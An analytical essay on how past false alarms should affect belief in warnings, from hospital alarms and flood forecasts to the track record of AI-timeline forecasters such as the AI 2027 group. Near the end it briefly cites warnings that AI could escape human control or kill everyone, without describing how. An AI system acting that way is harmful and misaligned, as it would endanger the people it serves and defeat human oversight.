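When missing a true alarm would do great harm, answering only 10% of alarms because only 10% are true is almost as bad as ignoring them all. The best policy is then to answer every alarm, whereas it is to answer none when a miss would do little harm, although the probability that an alarm is true is 10% in both cases.

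Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe probability matching as a general tendency to spread choices across options even when this lowers the total reward. But a nurse who answers 10% of alarms isn't necessarily making this mistake. If she uses what she knows about her patients to pick out the right 10%, she makes no errors.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) found less matching. Its 56 participants ran a simulated chemical plant and decided whether to rework a container each time an alarm said its contents were faulty. The alarm always had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, so its likelihood ratio was 2. Only the base rate of faulty containers varied, from about 5% to about 82%, which raised the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%.

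When 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, 16 of 21 participants answered nearly all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 participants ignored nearly all of them, 16 answered some, and 3 answered nearly all. Participants gained as many points for a right decision as they lost for a wrong one, so ignoring every alarm was the best policy when fewer than half were true.

Before the test, the researchers showed all participants the alarm system's actual numbers of hits, misses and false alarms. Participants in the same group therefore had good reason to give an alarm the same credence. Yet some ignored the alarms, some answered them and some did both at different times, so their response rates are a poor guide to what they believed.

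An aid can also be too unreliable to help in practice. Bartlett and McCarley found in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* that aids that were 85% or 96% reliable made people better at detecting signals, but an aid that was 60% reliable did not. An aid with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40% has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so an ideal user would still gain a little from it. A real user may lose that gain by weighing the advice badly or spending attention on it.

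### What changes when people can check

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 new participants check a container before deciding. A check took about eight seconds away from their other task. The tendency to ignore alarms almost disappeared. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, most participants checked nearly every one, and 98% of their decisions about those alarms were correct. They did worse when most alarms were true, because they often trusted the alarm and skipped the check.

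Participants whose alarms were 90% true accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container, but those whose alarms were 10% true would not accept the same risk of letting a faulty one pass, even though both mistakes carried the same point penalty. This caution reduced output in the other task. When half or more of the alarms were false, participants completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 when they had been unable to check.

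In a third experiment, each check took about 14 seconds, which had little effect. The fourth kept the short check but added another task. When only 10% of the alarms were true, participants ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. The alarms were no less reliable than in the second experiment, and participants had the same information about them but less time.

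### Disbelief, lack of time and dulled attention

The fourth experiment shows that people can start ignoring alarms without any new reason to doubt them. In real hospitals, workload can have the same effect. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working hours reacting to alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* notes that when several patients' alarms sound together, a nurse has to choose between them. In the 2015 video study, an alarm sounded every 90 seconds on average (80 in two hours). Even a nurse who believed every alarm would have had only 40 minutes left for other work if she spent a minute on each.

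Dulled attention is a different response. The staff who couldn't recall the alarms in 2010 may never have considered whether those alarms were true. A person who has stopped noticing a sound can still accurately estimate, when asked, how often it signals an emergency.

Of the reasons a nurse might not respond to an alarm, only disbelief involves a change in credence, and it may be justified. On a ward where 1% of alarms need action, a nurse who knows nothing else about the patient should put the chance that the next alarm needs action at about 1%. If she doesn't go because two other patients need her, or because she didn't hear the alarm, her delay doesn't show how likely she thinks it is to need action. Similarly, a reader who skips an article about a new date for human-level AI may think the forecast unlikely, or may be tired of such articles.

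The number of recent false alarms can't show whether nurses respond slowly because of doubt, workload or noise, since all three tend to rise with it. An experimenter could change only the number of alarms and keep the share of true ones constant. If nurses then responded more slowly to more alarms, lower credence would be an unlikely explanation. Asking nurses how likely an alarm is to be serious, just before they find out, would measure their belief directly.

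### Removing false alarms

Hospitals can remove many false alarms without making the monitor less likely to catch an emergency. Drew and colleagues found that 91% of false asystole alarms and 94% of false pause alarms occurred while at least one of the seven available leads showed a heartbeat, so a program that used all seven could have avoided most of them. The hospital made alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm silent, because the rhythm needs no treatment. The researchers expected this change to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

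Delaying alarms is riskier. If a monitor waited until ventricular tachycardia had lasted ten seconds, it would drop 85% of the true alarms, nearly all for episodes that need no treatment. Waiting 30 seconds would remove more, but all 12 episodes that lasted that long were cardiac arrests, and staff would have been alerted half a minute later. For blood oxygen, Drew and colleagues cite an estimate that lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could cut alarms by 70%, but it came from old recordings, with no data on what would have happened to the patients. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A delay would silence most of these, but some brief drops in oxygen may matter.

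Fewer false alarms should help staff respond to true ones, but a fall in the number of alarms does not prove that staff respond better. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that the share of alarms investigated and dealt with by intensive care nurses rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after they received a manual on handling alarms. These figures combine true and false alarms, so some or all of the increase may have come from responses to false ones.

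Measuring the response to true alarms takes far more observation because they are rare. The later Philadelphia study recorded 50 critical alarms in 551 hours, about one every 11 hours. Comparing 200 such alarms before a change with 200 after it would take about 4,400 hours of video, eight times as much as that study had.

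## When a doubtful warning is still worth acting on

A nurse who thinks an alarm has a 1% chance of being serious may still be right to go to the patient, because the walk takes a minute and the patient could die if she doesn't. False alarms can lower her credence in the next alarm, but they don't change how long the walk takes or what could happen if she stays away.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose protection costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that the event would otherwise cause. A person who protects herself pays *C* whatever happens. If she does nothing, she loses *L* with probability *p*, an average loss of *pL*. Protection is the cheaper choice on average when

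*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

If *C* is 1 and *L* is 20, the threshold is 5%. The earlier alarm that left a 15% chance of the event is then worth acting on, even though 85% of its warnings are false. Over 100 such warnings, protection would cost 100, and doing nothing would lose 300. This threshold justifies tolerating up to 19 false alarms for each true one.

The forum post *When should the fire alarm go off* applies the same comparison to important future risks. Its example is a sprinkler system, which can save a building from fire but does damage if it goes off whenever there is dust in the air.

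Discounting a warning because of past false alarms changes the decision only if it moves the probability of the event across the threshold for acting. The table shows an alarm with a hit rate of 90% for an event with a base rate of 1%. The last three columns show whether a person should protect herself.

| False alarm rate | Chance of the event after a warning | Threshold 0.5% | Threshold 5% | Threshold 20% |
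|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10% | 8% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20% | 4% | Yes | No | No |
| 90% | 1% | Yes | No | No |

Suppose a hearer's threshold for protecting herself is a credence of 5%. If she learns that the false alarm rate is 10% and not 5%, she should lower her credence from 15% to 8%, but still protect herself. If the rate turns out to be 20%, her credence should fall to 4%, and she should stop acting on the warning. With a threshold of 0.5%, the base rate alone is high enough that she should protect herself all the time, with or without a warning, whatever the record of false alarms. With a threshold of 20%, the warning wasn't worth acting on even at her original credence of 15%.

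A hearer who can't decide how much to discount a warning can average the credences she finds plausible. If she thinks the right figure after the warning is equally likely to be 15% or 1%, her overall credence is 8%, and she should act. A wrong choice does little harm when her credence is near the threshold. Protecting herself at 4% leaves her 0.2 worse off on average, while doing nothing at 15% leaves her 2 worse off.

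### Repeated costs, partial protection and waiting

The money a family spent on the last unnecessary evacuation is gone whether or not they leave this time, so it is no reason to stay. Past evacuations can still change the decision if each one makes the next harder to afford. If someone would lose her job after a third absence from work, *C* might rise from 1 to 4. The threshold would then be 20%, so she should stay home if the warning carries a 15% chance. Repeated warnings can also justify a different kind of protection. Ten warnings that each carry a 4% chance don't justify ten evacuations, but their combined expected loss is 8, which would justify a shelter that costs 5 and lasts through all of them.

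Protection often fails. If the harm still occurs in a fraction *f* of the cases where people protect themselves, the threshold rises to

*C* ÷ ((1 − *f*)*L*)

With *C* = 1 and *L* = 20, protection that fails a quarter of the time is worth buying when credence in the warning is above 6.7%. If the protection fails half the time, the threshold rises to 10%. Lowering credence from 15% to 8% because of past false alarms would therefore change the decision only in the second case.

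A resident may also have a smaller precaution available. Suppose packing a bag and filling the car costs 0.1 and would prevent a quarter of the loss, while leaving costs 1 and would prevent all of it. She should do nothing if the probability of the loss is below 2%, pack if it is between 2% and 6%, and leave if it is above 6%. A warning discounted for past false alarms may therefore still justify packing.

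Waiting for better information is a further choice. Suppose a second report will settle whether the danger is real, and a resident has a 15% credence in it now. Leaving at once costs 1. If she waits and the danger always allows time to escape, she pays 1 only when it is real, an average of 0.15. If there is a chance *h* that the danger arrives before she can leave, waiting costs

0.15 × (20*h* + 1 − *h*)

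This is less than 1 as long as *h* is below about 30%. With a credence of 50%, she should wait only if *h* is below about 5%. A lower credence is therefore a reason to spend longer checking, if there is time. The Carnation resident's plan to check whether the next dam siren was real was reasonable only if she would have time to do so before the water reached her.

### A warning threshold for people who may not respond

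A forecaster who expects everyone to obey should warn whenever the probability exceeds *C*/*L*, the cost of responding divided by the loss it would prevent. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to the fable. Responding costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 at $10 an hour, and a wolf that kills three $200 sheep costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf at any probability above 10%. Up to 90% of his warnings might then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

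Roulston and Smith then let the share of people who respond depend on how often warnings are false. In their simplest version, forecast probabilities are accurate and evenly spread between 0 and 100%, and the share who respond equals the warning threshold. If protection costs almost nothing, their formula gives these results:

| Warning threshold | False alarm ratio | Events preceded by a warning | People who respond | Loss prevented |
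|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 35% | 91% | 30% | 27% |
| 58% | 21% | 66% | 58% | 38% |
| 80% | 10% | 36% | 80% | 29% |

With full compliance, the best threshold would be close to zero. Here it is 58%, because a lower threshold would lead too many people to ignore warnings and a higher one would miss too many events. The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. That looks much too high under the ordinary rule, but Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance may justify it.

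They also varied the rarity of the event and people's intolerance of false alarms. When *C*/*L* was 1%, high-probability forecasts were fairly common and listeners were mildly intolerant, the best threshold was about 30%. Raising the threshold from 1% to that level increased compliance from about 40% to 79% and cut average costs by more than half. When events were rare and listeners were very intolerant, the saving was below 5%. Those listeners respond only to near-certain forecasts, which forecasters can hardly ever give for rare events.

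The compliance curve is the weak point, because Roulston and Smith assumed it rather than measured it. They acknowledged that researchers poorly understood the real relationship between false alarms and compliance, and that people may copy their neighbours. If false alarms have as little effect as Lim's tornado surveys found, the best threshold returns to *C*/*L*. The road-salting experiment also conflicts with the curve, because compliance fell at the highest threshold too, where the advice missed most freezing nights.

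### Trust that changes after every flood and false alarm

Roulston and Smith's listeners have a fixed tolerance for false alarms. In *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022) built a flood model in which trust changes from year to year. A town's preparedness is the average of two scores between 0 and 1, one for its memory of past floods and one for its trust in the warning system. Memory rises after a damaging flood and then loses half its value in 25 years. Trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning, falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood, and stays the same after a year when forecasters correctly gave no warning.

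Preparedness reduces flood damage only when a warning comes first, and even a fully prepared town suffers 20% of the damage it would suffer unprepared. If memory is at 0.4 and trust at 0.8, a flood that follows a warning does 38% of the full damage. If five false alarms lower trust to 0.3 and memory stays the same, the same flood does 57%.

The researchers compared warning thresholds in 1,000-year simulations. When they left trust out and made protection free, the best policy was to warn at the slightest risk. When they included trust, that policy did badly even with free protection, because each false alarm increased the damage from later floods. The threshold mattered most in towns with high levees, where floods are too rare for residents to remember them well or for forecasters to have many chances to regain trust. The best threshold also depended on which mistake reduced trust more. Forecasters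 needed a higher threshold when a false alarm reduced trust by 0.8 and a miss by only 0.1 than when the two figures were reversed.

Sawada and colleagues advise forecasters to make their forecasts as accurate as possible before adjusting the warning threshold to the public's reactions. They also think weather agencies must work harder to earn trust where levees are high.

These results depend on a rule for trust that the 2021 preprint *Socio-meteorology* calls simple and not fully supported by data. The preprint cites a tornado study that found a cry-wolf effect over the long term but no significant one over the short term. In the preprint's model, however, a single false alarm lowers trust at once. The rule also gives forecasters no credit for being right when they issue no warning. Townspeople who do give that credit, as in the earlier Bayesian example, would lose trust more slowly than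 the model predicts.

### Orders from an authority with different priorities

People can also distrust a warning because they know why someone gave it. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, analysed a game between an authority and an evacuee. The authority sees a detector reading and decides whether to order an evacuation. The evacuee sees only the order, but knows how accurate the detector is and what each side stands to lose.

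Suppose the danger has a base rate of 1%, the detector is right 90% of the time, and residents will leave if the chance of danger is above 5%. After a danger reading, the chance is about 8%. If the authority gives orders only then, everyone should obey. But an authority that cares little about the burden of leaving may want residents out even after a calm reading, when the chance is 0.1%, so it has a reason to order them out after some calm readings too. Once it gives orders after about 8% of calm readings, an order means only a 5% chance of danger. Residents then have no more reason to leave than to stay, and some of them stay.

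Nobody in this game remembers false alarms. Residents lose trust because they work out the authority's incentives, so apologising for past errors would not help. Rigos and colleagues recommend better detectors, because a good detector's reading of no danger would reassure the authority too. Making each order more expensive for the authority would also restore trust, but it would waste resources. They also advise managers to announce evacuation drills in advance, since an unannounced drill is an evacuation order given when there is no danger. This advice goes beyond their equations, which don't include drills.

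They did not test the game on data, and their own numerical example of the effect appears to be wrong. In that example, the danger has a base rate of 0.05%, and the evacuee should leave if the probability of danger is above about 0.013%. Orders are at least as likely in danger as in safety, so an order cannot lower the evacuee's credence below the base rate, even if the authority gives orders constantly, and he should obey every one. The effect needs a base rate below the evacuee's threshold, as in the example with a base rate of 1% and a threshold of 5%.

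### Advice to people who issue warnings

A yes-or-no warning applies one threshold to everyone, although a family with a car and a hospital with 200 patients face very different costs. Roulston and Smith conclude that forecasters should publish only probabilities unless they are willing to state and defend their assumptions about users' costs and tolerance for false alarms.

Experiments support this advice. In the road-salting experiment, adding a probability improved compliance and decisions. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had students play 100 rounds in which they could pay a fixed cost for protection or risk losing 100 tokens, with the chance of a loss averaging 50%. The sensible default was to take the risk when protection cost 75 tokens and to pay when it cost 25. A forecast was valuable mainly when it gave students a reason to abandon the default.

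| When the forecast favoured | Probability only | Recommendation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying 75 against the default | 88% did so | 62% | 82% |
| Refusing to pay 25 against the default | 94% did so | 68% | 91% |

Recommendations worked slightly better at keeping people with the default. But in the study's statistical model, the odds of following a recommendation to abandon the default fell by about 9% with each earlier wrong forecast, compared with about 5% when students saw the probability. In a second experiment, explaining how the recommendations were calculated did not make up for leaving out the probability.

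People can misunderstand a warning even when it states a probability. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist, although he had said only that the chance was low but high enough to justify checking. Forecasters can reduce this risk by giving both the probability and a recommended action. In Bolton and Katok's experiment, this combination captured most of the benefit of each.

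The evidence for explaining misses is thinner. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, adds only that an explanation can make people more willing to accept repeated false alarms and near misses. Adam asked people about flood alerts before and after a game that put them in the forecaster's position. The share who intended to always be vigilant rose from 59% to 68%. The exact percentages are consistent with a group of 34, in which the increase would be three people. Participants reported what they intended to do, and many had recently lived through a flood.

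Woodhouse, who had searched for failed predictions of AI catastrophe, advised AI safety advocates to emphasise their uncertainty and to present strict proposals as protection against a possible, not certain, disaster. She also suggested, less confidently, that they make fewer and less specific forecasts, because planning for 2027 would hardly differ from planning for 2028. Nobody seems to have tested whether this protects credibility, and critics can object that no observation could refute vaguer forecasts. Forecasts that give a range of years and a probability avoid false precision and can still be scored.

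One reader replied that hedged language rarely produces urgent political action. He thought overconfidence makes advocates less credible mainly to technical experts, while the people who matter now are the public and officials. He offered no evidence, and Bolton and Katok's students were more willing to abandon their default when they saw a probability. But the students played 100 rounds for small sums, so their behavior is a poor guide to how a government would make one expensive and contested decision, and the objection remains open.

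A forecaster who believes disaster is 10% likely may be tempted to say 90% because she fears that officials will ignore the lower figure. If she says 90% and nothing happens, her credibility relative to a rival who said 5% is multiplied by about 0.11, compared with 0.95 if she had said 10%. She could instead say 10% and add what protection would cost and what it would save. If protection is worth its cost whenever the chance of disaster is above 5%, her honest figure is already a sufficient reason to act.

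## How far the record should discount today's AI dates

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date. The reader's base rate for that date, which she has already lowered because human-level AI hasn't arrived so far, is 10%. If the forecaster is informative, she should accept his 50%. If he isn't, she learns nothing from him and should stay at 10%. She doesn't know which he is, so her credence is a mixture:

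credence = *w* × 50% + (1 − *w*) × 10%

Here *w* is the chance that the forecaster is informative. If she starts with *w* at 80%, her credence is 42% before she considers anyone's past failures.

### Charging one forecaster with other people's failures

Most of the failures on record are other people's, so she should count only part of them against him. She can do this roughly by multiplying the effective number of independent failures by the transfer weight, which is the share of one group's average error that she should expect from another group. Three independent failures count as a third of a failure at a weight of 0.11, and as one failure at a weight of one third. Ten count as three at a weight of 0.3. In the two-type model, each whole failure multiplies the odds that he is informative by 40/90, and a third of a failure multiplies them by the cube root of that, about 0.76.

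| Failures charged | Chance that he is informative | Credence in the event |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 42% |
| One third | 75% | 40% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 26% | 20% |
| 65 | Almost 0% | 10% |

The last row shows the result for a critic who counts every forecast in Muehlhauser's collection as a separate failure and holds all of them against the new forecast.

These figures are illustrative, and the multiplication is a shortcut. It treats the transfer weight as a share of a failed forecast, when it is actually a share of an average error in years. The transfer weight and the effective number are also both smaller when the record comes from only a few groups, so multiplying them may correct twice for the same correlation and make the discount too small.

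The next table starts from the case with one failure charged, where credence is 36%, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Less favourable value | Credence | More favourable value | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting trust in the forecaster | 50% | 22% | 95% | 46% |
| Failures charged | 3 | 20% | One third | 40% |
| How often an informative forecaster's dates fail | 20% | 29% | 70% | 40% |
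| Base rate | 4% | 33% | 20% | 39% |

Over these ranges, starting trust matters most, and the number of failures charged matters almost as much. The base rate matters least, although it would matter more to someone who had lost most of her trust in the forecaster. By the cost-loss rule, a reader whose threshold for acting is 5% should act in every case in both tables. With a threshold of 25%, her decision would depend on how much she discounts the forecast.

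### What current forecasters have got wrong

Initial trust in a forecast should depend mainly on the forecaster's own record. Their past failures count in full because they bring all the same habits to the next forecast, so one recent miss can outweigh several by other people in the 1960s.

Some heads of AI companies have a poor record. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, guessed that AI would probably be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI would surpass human intelligence by the end of that year (Mint, *Elon Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence by end of 2026*, 2026). On 31 August 2026, he said AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, compares the first and last of these statements in *Elon Musk is on a prediction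 rampage* (2026) and sees the same prediction with the date moved back. The latest version leaves out physical work, but the predicted wait is still under two years.

If Musk were the forecaster in the example, a reader might count two failures against him, one inherited from earlier forecasters and one of his own. She should then be 44% sure that he is informative, and her credence in the event should be 28%. If 2026 also ends without the event, those figures should fall to 26% and 20%.

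Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, marks this as false in the relevant sense. She graded 12 predictions about 2025 from various people and found ten false, one partly correct and one fully correct. The correct one was Marcus's forecast that no single system would complete more than four of a list of hard tasks that year. Nine of the ten false predictions overestimated AI, and the tenth, Taylor's own, underestimated it.

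Taylor calls her collection a convenience sample and notes that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect impressive results. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has the same weakness, because its anonymous compilers say they log the loudest predictions. By August 2026 they had settled five of 12 predictions, four of them misses. The one hit was a gold-medal score by an AI system at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

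The AI Futures Project has the best-documented record. It published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025 and graded it the following February. It had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and the best system scored 74.5%. It also expected OpenAI to be worth $500 billion by June 2025, a valuation the company reached in about October. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, and most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace.

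These forecasters graded themselves, but not by the most flattering method. Their headline figure, progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, and the forecasters did not want one subject to dominate. The lowest scores went to estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that those scores were low mostly because the group had revised its estimate of the starting level, not because the speed-up had grown slowly.

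A grade like this is more useful than a count of failures because readers can apply it directly to the forecast. In *AI 2027*, AI advances from fully automating coding to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, the same advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The correction and the forecast share the same people, method and subject, so readers don't have to judge how much one group's record should count against another's forecast.

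One of the scenario's writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, has a longer record. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast that Scott Alexander praises in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander also lists its errors, two of which put events too late. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022, and he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, so he is a friendly judge, but anyone can check these dates.

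### Forecasts that expected too little

Several recent forecasts erred towards late dates, so a reader can't simply move every new date later. Epoch AI published the results of a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and social media, had forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 81% |
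| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents overestimated public concern and progress in programming, but underestimated most other things. They underestimated revenue by almost half even though they were far from sceptical about AI. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress.

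In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later scored about equally well on short-term forecasts. Epoch AI's explanation is that someone can predict rapid gains on tests and still expect a long wait, because she doubts that tests measure what matters. Predicting next year's benchmark results accurately is therefore only modest evidence that a forecaster's date for human-level AI is right.

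The largest recent error in this direction came from the AI Futures Project. Its forecasters had moved their dates later during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still.

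In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If a rival forecaster had given it 20%, and METR's figures are right, the group's credibility relative to the rival falls to less than a fifth of what it was.

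Others also expected too little. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Assessors deserve a little more trust when they report something they did not expect than when they confirm their own forecast.

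METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the main published measure. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Human researchers still control the work, though staff said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

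The group's dates have thus moved later and then earlier within about 18 months. Forecasters who always put the event a fixed distance away would only move their dates later. The reversal suggests that the group has been too sure of each date, and the correction for overconfidence is to widen the range of likely dates rather than shift it, as one would for bias. Suppose a forecaster expects a wait of eight years, with a 95% range from three to 21. He gives the event a 2.5% chance of happening within three years. If his errors are twice as large as he thinks, measured in proportion to the wait, the right figure is about 16%. A reader who distrusts his precision should raise her credence in an early arrival as well as in a very late one.

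Lifland and colleagues now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They define this as an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz, who shares much of their worry, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

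Readers can work out the penalty for a miss in advance. Suppose "probably" means 60% and a rival says 20%. If 2027 ends without such a system, the group's credibility relative to the rival would be multiplied by 40/80, or 0.5. For a forecaster who had said 40%, the factor would be 60/80, or 0.75. If the system arrives by then, the group's credibility relative to the rival would triple, and the other forecaster's would double.

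Mowshowitz also objects to considering the record at all. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, he writes, "Past predictive failures are not what is important." He is right that a forecaster's old mistakes don't affect what AI will do next year, and experts who can judge the evidence themselves need the record less. But most readers can't judge a model of AI progress, let alone redacted data from inside a company, so the forecaster's reliability is much of the evidence they have.

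### The 2026 dispute over track records and motives

Critics made two charges against the people issuing warnings in 2026: that their predictions keep failing and that they gain from making them.

The writer Casey Mock made the first charge in an essay about three years of "doomer propaganda". Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes him as saying that the doomers' forecasts have been "nearly without exception, wrong". In the passage Marcus quotes, Mock mainly complains that they treated politics as predictable and failed to foresee how officials would behave once those officials believed AI was decisive. He lists no failed dates there. The error he describes may be serious, but it doesn't concern when human-level AI will arrive.

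In summer 2025, Marcus thought forecasts of two to three years were implausible because language models still made elementary mistakes and had no reliable model of the world. He also fears that repeated false claims will leave people unprepared when human-level AI does come. But he disagrees with the forecasters about timing and hardly at all about the need to prepare. He wants much more work on AI safety and says that even 10 or 20 years would not be a lot of time.

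Ioan Marc Jones, a freelance writer, goes further in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug. He reviews warnings of lost jobs, imminent risks and loss of control, and concludes, "None of that has come to pass." He adds Bill Gates's promise to end spam, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse and Musk's trip to Mars. These promises belong to a much wider reference class, and the only error they plausibly share with AI dates is exaggeration by people with something to sell. Jones also mocks a warning that can't have failed yet, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within about ten years. Even if that estimate is right, the ten years will pass without the disaster nine times out of ten. Jones himself says there is a serious risk of AI helping to build biological weapons or attack infrastructure.

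Taylor's list gives the first charge some support, since 10 of the 12 graded predictions about 2025 were false. The Epoch AI survey gives it much less. The charge fits bold public statements better than it fits forecasts that researchers collected systematically.

The second charge is that AI companies stand to gain money and power from their warnings. The investor Michael Burry called their push for slower development "self-serving", according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. He argued that a company makes its product look powerful by calling it dangerous, and that a slowdown would protect the leading American companies from Chinese and open-source rivals. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get rules that would sideline competitors, Daily Sabah reports. Marcus told reporters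 that the companies' talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing". OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced preliminary filings for a stock-market listing in early June.

The timing of a listing is weak evidence either way. Marcus found the warnings suspicious because a listing was near. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, later said the company would not list its shares in 2026. Burry found that suspicious too, because a delay would give the company time and strengthen the story that its technology was extraordinary. If critics would cite the same motive whether a company lists its shares or waits, its decision isn't evidence of that motive.

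A motive to warn raises a forecaster's false alarm rate, which makes his warning weaker evidence. Suppose that in 80% of the cases where human-level AI is near, and 20% of the cases where it isn't, a disinterested forecaster warns that it is. His warning has a likelihood ratio of 4, so by Bayes' theorem it should raise a reader's credence from 10% to 31%. Now suppose a second forecaster has the same information but gains from warning, and so also warns in half of the cases where the first would stay silent. His hit rate is 90%, but his false alarm rate is 60%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, and his warning should raise the reader's credence from 10% to only 14%. If he would warn whatever he knew, the reader's credence should stay at 10%.

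Proof that a company had a motive to warn would therefore cancel some or all of the credence its announcement had added, but it would not show that human-level AI is far off. The company need not be lying, since, as Tom's Guide points out, it can sincerely believe a warning and also profit from it.

Financial motives can also lead people to hold back warnings. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, opposed a coordinated slowdown, and both have businesses to protect. A reader who discounts warnings from people with a financial interest should discount reassurances from such people for the same reason.

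In October 2026 Alexander replied to the charge about motives on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argues first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers known as the godfathers of AI, and points out that the third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Some people also spoke out against their own financial interests. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up more when he left Anthropic in September.

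His second argument is that the heads of the companies said the same things before they started them. Amodei debated the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman said superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

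These facts make it hard to believe that the companies invented the danger to sell shares, but they are weaker evidence for the dates, partly because a sincere forecast can still be uninformative. Also, none of the early statements Alexander quotes named a year, so a company head could have sincerely feared AI for years and still shade his forecasts towards dates that please investors.

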